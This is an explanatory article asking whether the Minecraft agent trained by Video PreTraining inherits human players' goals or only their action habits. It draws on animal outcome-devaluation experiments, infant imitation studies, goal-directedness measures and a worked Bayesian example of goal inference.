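# Whether Imitating Human Gameplay Gives an AI Agent Human Goals: The Case of Minecraft

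## Video PreTraining, Minecraft, and the question of inherited goals

Video PreTraining (VPT) is a method for training a neural network to play a computer game by imitating people in ordinary online videos of that game. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues introduced it at OpenAI in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) and tried it on Minecraft. Their network trained on about 70,000 hours of play. It learned to predict the players' key presses and mouse movements, which let it play the game through the same controls. The team then rewarded a version of the network for collecting the items that lead to a diamond pickaxe, one of the game's most advanced tools. The work raises the question of whether a system that learns to copy what people do also acquires their goals.

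In a new Minecraft world, the imitation-trained agent walks up to a tree, points at the trunk and holds down the attack button. After three seconds, a block of wood breaks loose as a log that the agent can collect. The agent acts 20 times a second, so this takes 60 attack actions in a row. Baker and colleagues point out that an agent deciding at random whether to attack would have a (1/2)^60 chance of doing this, which is less than one in a quintillion.

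So the chopping is no accident, but its purpose is much less clear. A human player who chops a tree usually wants the wood for something, perhaps a tool or the wall of a house. The agent may also be chopping to get wood, or it may be chopping because, in the videos, a trunk at close range usually comes just before a long press of the attack button. In the second case, it might keep chopping even with an inventory full of logs. The three seconds of chopping look the same either way. The difference would show up in unfamiliar situations, where an agent that wants wood should find another way to get it and an agent with a chopping habit should not.

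### The game and the route to a diamond pickaxe

A Minecraft world is made of cubic blocks of earth, stone, wood and other materials. The game generates a new world each time a player starts a new game. Players break blocks to collect them and place them to build. In survival mode, the mode relevant here, they start with nothing, need food, and face monsters after dark. The game sets no goal for them. *Statistical Analysis of Player Behavior in Minecraft* (Müller, Kapadia and colleagues, 2015) describes the basic game as a sandbox with "no obvious goals".

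The game does have a strict order in which things become possible. A player crafts logs into planks, and planks into sticks and a crafting table, which allows more complicated recipes. At the table, the player can make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine cobblestone. The player then uses cobblestone to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and the furnace smelts the ore into ingots, with coal or spare wood as fuel. The ingots are used to make an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds. Three diamonds and two sticks make a diamond pickaxe.

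Baker and colleagues timed proficient players along this route:

| Milestone | Median time from a fresh start | Game actions |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 50 seconds | 970 |
| Wooden tools | 1.2 minutes | 1,390 |
| Stone tools | 2.3 minutes | 2,790 |
| Diamond pickaxe | more than 20 minutes | more than 24,000 |

The last row gives only a lower bound. Fewer than half of the players' 20-minute attempts produced a diamond pickaxe, so the team could not report a median. Players spend much of the time searching. Even with an iron pickaxe, they often need more than 10,000 further actions, or over eight minutes, to find a diamond.

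The early steps in Minecraft serve almost any later project. *MineRL* (2019), which presents an earlier collection of recorded Minecraft play, charted which items players obtained immediately before others. Players seeking a diamond first obtained wood, torches and iron ore, and the routes to different items overlapped heavily. It is therefore hard to infer a player's purpose just from seeing them chop a tree in the first minute.

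### How the network learned to play

The main network in VPT is a *policy*, a function that takes what an agent has observed so far and returns probabilities for its next action. The observations are frames of the game screen at 128 by 128 pixels. An action is a combination of key presses, mouse buttons and mouse movement. To play, a program draws an action from the policy's probabilities, sends it to the game, feeds the next frame back in, and repeats this 20 times a second.

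The team trained the policy by *behavioural cloning*, which adjusts the network to predict as accurately as possible the action a *demonstrator* (the person whose play it imitates) took, given what the demonstrator had seen up to then. This method needs video frames paired with actions, but online videos show only the screen, not the keys the player pressed. Most of the VPT pipeline exists to supply these missing actions.

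The team first hired players through the freelancing site Upwork, at $20 an hour, and recorded their screens along with every key press and mouse movement. At first it told them to "play the survival mode of Minecraft like you normally would", and later it also set tasks, such as collecting as much wood as possible. The team used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, a second network that predicts which keys and mouse movements the player used at each moment of a video.

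Inferring what a player did is easier than predicting what they will do, because the inverse dynamics model can use frames from both before and after the action. If the inventory screen appears in the next frame, the player has almost certainly just pressed the inventory key. On contractor recordings that Baker and colleagues kept out of training, the model got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movement.

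The 90.6% figure needs some care because overall accuracy can hide failures on rare actions, as Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pixels to Keys*. In Minecraft, a rare key press that opens the inventory can matter more to a player's plans than another step forward. Still, the errors don't seem to have seriously impaired the imitation. The VPT team trained several inverse dynamics models on different amounts of contractor data and cloned a policy from each one's labels. Crafting rates rose until about 100 hours of data and then hardly changed.

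Next came the videos. Searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" turned up about 270,000 hours. The team wanted only survival mode, on a computer, without face cameras or channel logos over the picture, and about 70,000 hours passed the filter. The inverse dynamics model then supplied an estimated action for every frame, and the policy trained on these estimates. For a clip of $T$ frames, training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that achieve

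$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T).$$

Here $o_t$ is the frame at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action that the inverse dynamics model assigned to it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The penalty is close to zero when the policy gave that action a high probability, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The inverse dynamics model uses the whole clip to label each action, including later frames, while the policy has only the frames up to step $t$. The formula has no term for logs, tools or any other result in the game.

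People do nothing in about 35% of frames, while they wait for something or fetch a glass of water. Early cloned policies frequently did nothing in over 95% of frames, so the team departed from straightforward copying by removing idle frames from the training data.

The finished policy has half a billion adjustable weights and took about nine days to train on 720 graphics processors. It is called the VPT *foundation model*, meaning a broadly trained network that later training can specialise. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, from Standard Intelligence, puts the VPT agent's context at six seconds. Standard Intelligence is a San Francisco company that has since built on the same recipe. The design also lets the network draw on stored activity from earlier in the same video. Even so, an agent with such a short memory, partway through a 20-minute project, has to get much of its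 information about past progress from the current screen, such as the row of carried items along the bottom.

*Fine-tuning*, or further training on something narrower, came last. In one branch the team continued behavioural cloning on about 3,000 hours of video from the first five minutes of recordings whose descriptions suggested a brand-new world. The result is the *early-game model*. The team then trained this model by *reinforcement learning*, which works by trial and error: the agent acts, a program hands out a number called the *reward* when certain things happen, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. The program gave reward for each item on the route to a diamond pickaxe. Unlike cloning, this stage scores outcomes. The resulting *diamond-pickaxe agent* made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. (To save computing power the team ran this branch on a smaller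 network, with about 248 million weights, so the diamond-pickaxe agent is a descendant of the foundation model's smaller sibling.)

The method has spread well beyond this agent. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) credits VPT with the simple two-step version, which labels the actions in videos and then trains an agent to imitate them, and lists successors in driving, computer use and robotics. VPT's labelling model worked only in Minecraft, but *D2E* (2025) trains one that also labels games it wasn't trained on. Standard Intelligence applied the approach to 11 million hours of screen recordings.

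For a related system, *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) cloned play from over 1,000 games, using videos that show the player's controller inputs on screen so that their software could read the actions directly from the picture. They found no benefit from giving the policy more than one past frame. They attribute this to action games, where the opening view usually makes clear what to do, so the result may not carry over to a slow game like Minecraft. Still, it suggests that a policy can get far using only the current screen.

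### What "inheriting a goal" could mean

Here, a *goal* is an outcome that organises an agent's behaviour. The behaviour changes when the outcome is already in place, when the agent no longer wants it, or when another way of reaching it becomes available. An *action pattern*, or habit, is a regular link between situations and actions that does not depend on the outcome those actions usually produce. The claim that an imitator has picked up human goals could still mean several things, each requiring different evidence.

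One possibility is that the network represents what the player is after. Some of its internal activity would then depend on whether the player is gathering wood for a house or heading for a cave, because that difference helps predict the next key press. OpenAI makes a similar claim in its account of the project, writing that cloning "requires inferring what the person wants to do and how to accomplish it". Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that the network has the goal, just as a chess commentator can see that White is preparing an attack without hoping that it succeeds.

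Unlike a commentator's predictions, the policy's predictions determine what the agent does. If the network predicts that a player building a house would now fetch more wood, the agent fetches wood. So a representation of someone else's goal could steer the agent towards that goal.

A stronger claim is that the agent **pursues** the outcome, meaning that it acts to bring it about. An agent that pursues logs should go after one that rolls down a slope, and should stop chopping once it has enough. Pursuit can be brief, so an agent might reliably work towards the log in front of it for three seconds without any plan for the next ten minutes.

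A still stronger claim is that the agent **holds** the goal as its own across situations. An agent might work on a house whenever planks and a half-built wall are in view, but forget the house as soon as it turns to face a cave. It may well pursue the house while the wall is in view, but its goal depends on the scene and changes when the scene does. An agent that held the goal would keep looking for a way to continue the house, even in a desert with no trees or after dying and respawning.

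For an agent to inherit a goal from human players, the goal must have come from them. If the diamond-pickaxe agent persistently sought diamonds in every kind of world, that would be good evidence that it has a goal, but rather weak evidence that it got the goal from the players, since the reward program directly rewarded it for collecting diamonds.

### What the players were after

There was also no single human goal to pass on. The training videos came from searches for things such as survival guides, tutorials, "let's play" series and videos for complete beginners. Someone recording a tutorial chops a tree partly to get wood and partly to show viewers how it works. The contractors worked for an hourly wage, although their recordings reached the foundation model only indirectly, through the labels. The team gave them tasks that included building a basic house in ten minutes and making a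 diamond pickaxe in 20, both of which can start with chopping a tree.

Müller and colleagues measured this variety by running a Minecraft server for two months and sending players a chat message every 3 to 13 minutes asking what they were doing. In 708 answers, players reported building 286 times, mining 182, exploring 117, fighting 35 and something else 88. The sample was small (45 players, probably many of them students), and people in the middle of a fight may have been too busy to type. The answers also don't show why players were doing these things, since a person can mine in order to build.

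The same study tested how much of this shows in players' actions. A simple statistical classifier used two-minute tallies of game events, such as blocks broken and distance moved, to predict which of the four named activities a player had reported. It was right in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Actions therefore carry information about what a player is trying to do, and a large network that sees the screen might extract more of it than simple tallies can. But the classifier was still wrong in about a third of cases, even with such broad categories.

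A single player also has several purposes at once. The person at the tree may want this log within three seconds, a pickaxe within a minute or two, a shelter before dark, and an episode that people watch to the end. Behavioural cloning mixes these purposes across a great many players, and an agent could pick up the shortest-range one without any of the others. The wish to entertain seems the least likely to carry over to the agent. Roughly 17,000 hours of the videos had captions, in which players sometimes say what they are about to do and why, but the foundation model trained on the picture alone, after the filter had removed most of the face cameras and channel logos.

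## How to tell a goal from a habit

Psychologists who study animals have long had to work out whether an animal acts to get a result or out of habit. The two can look identical, and *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that a single action can come from both. Psychologists usually test this by changing the result and watching whether the behaviour changes too.

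### Spoiling the reward

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food might press because it wants the food and expects the lever to deliver it. Or the sight of the lever might trigger pressing, because pressing has so often produced food before. We can't tell which explanation is right while the food stays appetising. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two by making the food unappetising after training, a method called *outcome devaluation*.

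Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food, and a control group an aversion to the free food, by following that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered food. Those that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than the controls.

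The control rats had an aversion too, so feeling unwell or distrusting food in general can't explain the difference. The lever delivered nothing during the test, so no rat could discover then that pressing now led to nasty food. To press less, a rat had to combine two facts it had learned on separate occasions, that the lever gives this food and that this food is now bad. A pure habit links the lever to pressing and contains nothing about the food, so a change in the food can't weaken it.

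*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* shows why the food should be withheld during the test. Rats kept pressing a lever for food that now nauseated them, even though the lever delivered nothing, as expected of a habit. When the lever delivered the food again, one group pressed less, probably because the nauseating food punished the pressing directly. If that group had been tested only with the food present, its habit would have looked like goal-directed behavior.

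VPT's 70,000 hours of training video don't settle whether it acts from habit, because the evidence that enough practice turns any action into a habit is mixed, even for animals. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite one study suggesting that long training makes rats insensitive to devaluation, and another suggesting otherwise. For people, Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, cite five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining.

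Devaluation also affects some steps of a task more than others. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session in which the reward was sugar water, half the rats got the lithium injection immediately and half got it six hours later, too late to turn them against the sugar. The next day, with no reward on offer, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others did, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again since their illness performed the first action less often too.

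Making a diamond pickaxe takes a much longer chain of steps, starting with chopping trees. If an agent kept chopping after the pickaxe lost its value, that alone wouldn't show that the agent had no goal. An experimenter should also look at the steps closest to the pickaxe.

### Making the action unnecessary

*Contingency degradation* leaves the food as good as ever but breaks its connection with the action. After a rat has learned to press for food, the experimenter starts delivering the same food for free. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of the connection:

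$$\Delta P = P(O \mid A) - P(O \mid \neg A)$$

$\Delta P$ is the probability of the outcome $O$ when the animal performs the action $A$, minus its probability when the animal doesn't. In a rat experiment in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, food arrived with a probability of 0.05 per second whether or not the rat pressed, so $\Delta P$ was zero. A rat that presses to get food should now slow down, because pressing gains it nothing. A rat that presses out of habit should keep pressing for longer, since food still follows presses as often as it did before.

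Passing these tests shows that behaviour depends on the outcome, but it doesn't show that the animal plans ahead. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes an alternative called the successor representation, a stored record of which situations tend to follow which. An animal with such a record could pass a devaluation test by looking up what pressing the lever leads to and checking how much it values that now, without imagining any sequence of steps. This hardly matters for the Minecraft question, since an agent can pursue logs without planning.

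A more practical difficulty is that the rats learned during these experiments that the food made them ill, or that it now came for free. A trained VPT agent has fixed weights while it plays, and its short memory holds only recent events. It can't gradually learn that logs have become worthless, so a fair test has to make the change visible on the screen.

### Copying a movement or its purpose

Someone who imitates another person can copy the movement or pursue the result that person wanted. Research on machine imitation has a similar division. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes methods that learn how an expert acts, such as behavioural cloning, from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer why by looking for a reward function that would explain the expert's choices.

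When someone tries to do something and fails, copying their movements is different from pursuing their goal. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed 18-month-old children five unfamiliar toys, including a dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull. Ten children watched an adult pull it apart, and ten watched him try three times while his hand slipped off the end. Twenty more saw either no demonstration or aimless handling of the toys. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

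| What the children saw | Trials in which they completed the act |
|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations | 38 of 50 |
| Failed attempts only | 40 of 50 |
| Aimless handling | 20% |
| No demonstration | 24% |

The children who had seen only failures pulled the dumbbell apart without first copying the slip. They took about as long as the others, averaging 5.1 seconds compared with 4.0, so they probably didn't find the solution by trial and error. In a second experiment with 60 children, Meltzoff compared a person's failed attempts with a mechanical device making the same movements. Sixty percent of the children who watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the machine. This fits the idea that children look for a purpose behind human movements in particular. But no group saw the machine succeed, so children may just be less inclined to copy machines.

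VPT has no direct equivalent of Meltzoff's result. Its videos contain many successes as well as failures, so an agent that finishes chopping a tree may be copying players who finished. To repeat Meltzoff's test, someone would have to train an agent on videos of players who try to do something and never succeed. An agent that then completed the act would have gone beyond the movements in its data.

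A well-known 2002 experiment seemed to show even subtler reasoning in 14-month-old infants, who watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* reports a replication in which 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands had been free, but only 4 of 14 did when she had been holding a blanket around herself. The original explanation was that infants assume an adult with free hands must have a good reason for using her head, while an adult with full hands has no choice.

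The replication also included infants who got used to the blanket beforehand. In that group, 11 of 15 copied the head touch although the adult's hands were occupied, which suggests that the blanket had simply distracted the others. Another study, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no significant difference between covered and visible hands (10 of 20 infants against 4 of 10). So the evidence here that infants reason about purposes is fairly weak. An odd object in a test scene might also disrupt an artificial agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to goals.

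People also copy steps that obviously achieve nothing, which psychologists call *over-imitation*. In the classic experiment, an adult gets a reward out of a transparent puzzle box with a mixture of useful and useless actions. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children of three and four repeat the useless actions, while chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip them. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy useless actions more faithfully than preschoolers. Over-imitation also doesn't depend on wanting to please an experimenter. For *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo, and most of the visitors who watched someone open it, adults included, copied every irrelevant step.

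Those visitors presumably wanted the reward too, so a Minecraft agent that copies a pointless movement from human players may still be pursuing logs. A more informative test is to see what the agent does when its usual movements no longer produce logs.

### Scoring behaviour with a formula

Computer scientists have tried to measure how goal-directed a system's behaviour is. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting it. A "device" model maps inputs straight to actions, much like a habit. An "agent" model assumes that the system wants something and usually takes the best available action to get it. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

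$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability that the goal-seeking models, averaged together, gave to the observed actions, and $M_d$ is the same for the device models.

Orseau and colleagues compared how well goal models and device models predicted the path of a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. Each goal model assumed the triangle was heading for a particular balloon. The device models predicted each move using only the previous move and the contents of the square in front. When the triangle ran in circles or followed walls, the device models predicted its path far better. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the goal models by more than 900 to 1. The goal models also did better when the triangle reached a balloon by a clumsy route of 66 steps instead of 36.

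In another run, the triangle approached one balloon and then turned away towards another. Goal models limited to a single target balloon did worse than the device models, but they did much better once the target could change. Minecraft players often change what they are doing, so an analyst who assumes one fixed goal per game could mistake an agent with several brief goals for one with none.

Whether a system counts as an agent or a device depends on which models are compared. A goal-based model can easily outpredict a device model that sees one square of a grid, but the VPT network is itself a map from inputs to actions and predicts its own behaviour perfectly. Orseau and colleagues would also count the length of each description. Their example is the policy network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. Listing its weights takes enormous space,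 while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. On this view, calling a system an agent means that a goal is an efficient way to predict its behaviour, but doesn't establish what happens inside it.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a graded score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It starts from a candidate goal, written as a utility function $U$ that gives higher numbers to better outcomes. For a game in which the agent sees the full state $s_t$ at each step and picks one of $|A|$ actions, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

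$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is an imaginary player that favours actions with higher expected $U$ and is otherwise as random as possible. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours them. The formula uses the $\beta$ for which $\pi_\beta$ best predicts the real agent's actions $a_t$, and measures how much better those predictions are than random guessing.

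Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best imaginary player also goes for the cheese with probability 0.8, and the average log probability of its predictions is −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. (So does a mouse that always avoids it, since the score only measures whether the outcome looks accidental.)

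MacDermott and colleagues also found that an optimal agent's score fell when they enlarged the target area in a small grid world. Success at an easy task is weak evidence that an agent was trying to succeed. Similarly, carrying dirt is little evidence that an agent had dirt as a goal, since almost any digging produces it, while a diamond is much harder to get by accident.

MEG is seriously limited as a test of an imitator because it uses only the agent's action probabilities in the situations the agent ordinarily meets. A perfect clone of players who were pursuing wood would get exactly the players' score, whether it pursued wood or only reproduced their habits. The score also depends on which outcomes the analyst thinks to include, and computing it may be infeasible for an environment as complicated as Minecraft. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation could help separate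 true goals from spurious ones.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate a maze to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In a maze with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. The model could clearly use a key for a purpose, but keys also attracted it when they were useless. A single agent can therefore show both a goal and a habit, and a test should measure how often each one determines what the agent does.

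### Four tests for Minecraft

The same approach works for an agent whose habits come from Minecraft videos. An experimenter can supply an item in advance, make it useless, block the usual route to it, or offer a shorter one. The last two tests resemble the maze experiments reviewed in *Place vs. Response Learning*, which distinguish rats that have learned where the food is from rats that have learned which way to turn. A rat that has learned to turn right for food will turn right even from a new starting point where the food is on the left.

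| Test | Example | If the agent pursues the outcome | If it follows an action pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the item | Start beside a tree with plenty of logs already in the inventory | Chops less and moves on | Chops as usual |
| Make the item useless | Start at a crafting table with an iron pickaxe and the materials for a wooden one | Skips the wooden pickaxe | Crafts it anyway |
| Block the usual route | Put an unbreakable, see-through wall in front of a tree, with a way round | Goes round, or finds another tree | Attacks the wall where the trunk is in view |
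| Offer a shorter route | Leave loose logs on the ground near a tree | Collects the loose logs first | Walks past them to the trunk |

Each test needs a comparison, just as Adams and Dickinson needed rats with an aversion to the other food. An experimenter should compare an agent that starts with 64 logs with a copy that starts with 64 blocks of dirt, in case a full inventory slot alone changes its behaviour. Likewise, a test with loose logs needs a comparison with loose dirt. Such comparisons are easier with artificial agents than with rats, because the experimenter can run exact copies of one network in otherwise identical worlds. Each comparison needs many runs, because the policy samples its actions at random.

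Even with these controls, the habit column could be wrong about the first test. Players with plenty of logs usually stop chopping, so an imitator could have learned to stop whenever the inventory shows a large number beside the log icon, and it would then pass by habit. A more convincing test would use an arrangement that is rare in the videos, such as logs in a chest that the agent has just opened.

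Failure is ambiguous too, because an agent that keeps hitting the wall might want the wood but be unable to find its way round. The experimenter should first check that it can get round similar obstacles. The useless-item test also has to account for what the agent was rewarded for in training. The diamond-pickaxe agent earned reward for the wooden pickaxe itself, so if it makes one while holding a better tool, it could have the goal of getting that item.

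All four tests measure whether an agent pursues an outcome that is mostly in view. An experimenter could test whether an agent holds a goal over time by turning it away from a half-built house for longer than its memory lasts, then seeing whether it returns without a visible reminder.

### What behaviour can't settle

Passing all four tests would be good evidence that an agent's behaviour depends on outcomes, but it wouldn't show what mechanism produces that behaviour. A large enough collection of action patterns can produce the same behaviour as a goal in any finite set of tests, and even a complete record of behaviour can fit more than one goal.

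Animal research shows how long such a question can stay open. Dogs that had been given shocks they couldn't escape later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. One theory was that the animals had learned that their actions were useless. The other was that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals learn to overcome it when they have control. As Schulz and Scheuber recount, both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment for decades. Researchers then silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were turning a wheel to end shocks. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but in a new task a day later, they were as passive as rats that had never had control. This supported the second theory, in which the experience of control works through that brain region. Researchers can similarly measure or alter a neural network's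 internal activity, as they have done with the diamond-pickaxe agent.

Behaviour alone also cannot show whether a goal came from the players or from the rewards. Finding out requires comparing networks with different training histories, ideally copies of one network that differ only in whether they went through the training stage being tested.

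## Why predicting a player's actions can require inferring the player's purpose

The foundation model never received a reward, so if it has any goals, it must have got them from learning to predict what players do next. This training could produce goals because players usually act for reasons, and a network that can infer those reasons will predict the next action better than one that can't.

### What the best predictor computes

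The cloning loss is the sum of $-\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$ over the frames of a clip. Suppose 70% of players who have seen the same frames attack next and 30% walk on. A policy that gives attacking the probability $q$ has an average loss of $-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$, which is smallest when $q=0.7$. With more actions, the loss is still lowest when the policy's probabilities match how often players took each action, whether or not those actions were good.

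Now suppose that each player has a goal $g$, which the frames don't show directly. If $h$ stands for the frames so far, the probabilities that minimise the loss are

$$p(a\mid h)=\sum_g p(g\mid h)\,p(a\mid h,g).$$

The term $p(g\mid h)$ is the probability that a player with history $h$ has the goal $g$, and $p(a\mid h,g)$ is the probability that such a player takes action $a$ next if they have that goal. The best prediction averages $p(a\mid h,g)$ over the possible goals, weighting each goal by $p(g\mid h)$. As the video goes on, the weights shift towards the goals that would have made the player's earlier actions likely.

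This is the reasoning behind the remark by Baker and colleagues that a cloned model "must learn to infer intent".

The equation is a rule of probability, though, and doesn't describe how a network computes the answer. A network could learn direct links from scenes to actions that give nearly the same probabilities, without representing goals. The variable $g$ could also stand for anything hidden that affects a player's actions, such as skill or a habit of pausing to explain things to viewers, and need not be a goal in the ordinary sense.

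Inferring a player's goal helps predict their actions only when different goals lead to different actions, and early in the game they often don't. Many of the contractors who had to build a house spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools, as a player trying to get diamonds would.

### A worked example: a house or tools

Imagine that half of all players want a house and half want tools, and that every player has just collected four logs. Each player either makes a crafting table or chops another tree. Say that players who want tools make the table 90% of the time, and players who want a house make it 20% of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The best prediction is

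$$p(\text{table})=0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2=0.55.$$

A predictor given each player's goal would have an average loss of 0.41 on this decision, compared with 0.69 for one that always predicts 55%. Training to reduce this loss therefore favors predictors that use signs of the goal in earlier frames.

When the policy plays the game itself, it draws an action from these probabilities. Suppose it happens to make the table. No player with a goal made that choice, but the next frames look just like a video of someone who has made a crafting table, and most people who do that want tools. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the tools goal rises to $0.45/0.55$, or 82%. If later decisions also offer a tool-like and a house-like option with the same probabilities, the numbers develop like this:

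| Tool-like choices so far | Probability that the player wants tools | Probability that the next choice is tool-like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 82% | 77% |
| 2 | 95% | 87% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% |

The agent started with no preference between the two projects. A random draw set its course, and its own actions then reinforced it. The agent makes four tool-like choices in a row in 33% of games, as often as the players do. If it made each choice independently of the earlier ones, with a 55% chance of a tool-like choice each time, it would make four in a row in only 9% of games and would usually mix the two projects.

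A version of this problem arises even within a single frame. Baker and colleagues describe a case where half the players move forward and attack while the other half move left and drop an item. A network that predicts each key separately would give each of the four keys a 50% chance, and only one in eight sampled combinations would match something a player did. The team therefore had the network predict most key combinations jointly. Across frames, the agent's own history similarly helps keep its actions consistent.

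### Inferring a goal is not yet having one

In the equation, $g$ is the goal of a player who might have produced the frames so far. A system can estimate $g$ without acting on it. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trained a separate imitation policy for each of several possible goals and used the policies only to recognise someone else's goal. Given part of a route, the program picks the goal whose policy best predicts the movements. In one set of tests with six possible destinations, the version based on behavioural cloning scored 0.42 out of 1 when given 10% of a route and 0.84 when given 30%.

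Such a recogniser can also learn people's quirks. Elhadad and colleagues give the example of someone who always walks to the grocery through a park to the north. If this person sets off east, they are probably going to work, even though the eastern route to the grocery is just as short. The program would correctly infer that work is the more likely destination, but it wouldn't travel there itself.

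A cloned policy acts on its estimate of the player's goal, so once the tools goal has a probability of 99%, the agent behaves almost exactly like a player who wants tools. Whether it *pursues* tools in the sense used earlier depends on what the network has learned for $p(a\mid h,g)$. Players who want tools respond to setbacks, so a network that predicts them well must respond to setbacks too, at least the kinds that occur in the videos. The training loss doesn't measure its predictions in situations that no video contains, so two networks with the same loss might behave differently there. For example, one might find a new way to get a pickaxe while the other repeats the usual movements.

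This agent also differs from a person who wants tools because it has to infer its goal from what it has just done. The person would still want tools after making two house-like choices in a row. In the example, those choices would lower the agent's probability for the tools goal from 99% to 59%, even if both were flukes of random sampling.

An experimenter could reveal this difference, which recordings of ordinary play couldn't, by taking over the controls, making a few choices typical of building a house, and then giving the controls back. A player committed to making tools should return to that task, while the clone should become more likely to build a house.

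### How long a goal can last in a short memory

The agent's own actions can keep it on course only if it remembers them or sees their effects. The VPT network's window of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, is a useful length for a rough calculation, though the network's memory can extend further back.

Suppose that an agent has a 98% chance of carrying its goal over from one window to the next. Five minutes contain about 47 windows, so the chance of keeping the goal throughout is

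$$0.98^{47}\approx 0.39.$$

The chance that the agent still has its original goal falls to about 15% after ten minutes and about 2% after twenty, the time that proficient players often need for a diamond pickaxe. To have a 90% chance of keeping its goal for five minutes, the agent would need to keep it in about 99.8% of windows. The 98% figure is illustrative, not measured, and the calculation assumes that the risk of losing the goal is the same and independent in every window. Still, it shows how an agent could look purposeful over any few seconds but rarely finish a long project.

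The game itself can serve as a memory. A crafting table in view or a wooden pickaxe in the inventory is evidence that the goal is to make tools, so the estimate recovers. A half-built wall is similar evidence for the goal of building a house. Such visible reminders raise the 98% in the calculation and can also restore a goal that the agent had dropped.

Some goals leave no such trace. A player who decides to find a desert and build a pyramid there might walk for five minutes with nothing on the screen to suggest that plan. Death is another difficult case, because the player loses all their items and reappears near the starting point. Baker and colleagues didn't clear the network's stored activity when this happened, so that the agent could take its death into account, but it would have lost the most useful reminders of its goal.

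Robotics research suggests that a longer memory doesn't always help. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) cites work in which policies given longer histories learned coincidental patterns in them, because the demonstrations covered only a few of the possible histories. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that some modern robot policies make too little use of the past. The researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the previous one. It predicted the robots' actions less accurately than the human experts', which suggests that the robots' behaviour was less consistent from moment to moment. How much the VPT network uses its memory would need to be measured directly.

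### When the player knows something the agent can't see

In the house-or-tools example, the agent can safely treat its own actions as evidence of "its" goal. A crafting table works the same way whatever its maker wants, so nothing in the game will contradict the agent's guess. But players also have private knowledge about the world, and an agent that treats its own actions as evidence of that knowledge can make serious mistakes.

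*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, without being told where the prize is, it picks one at random. It then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true probability is still one half.

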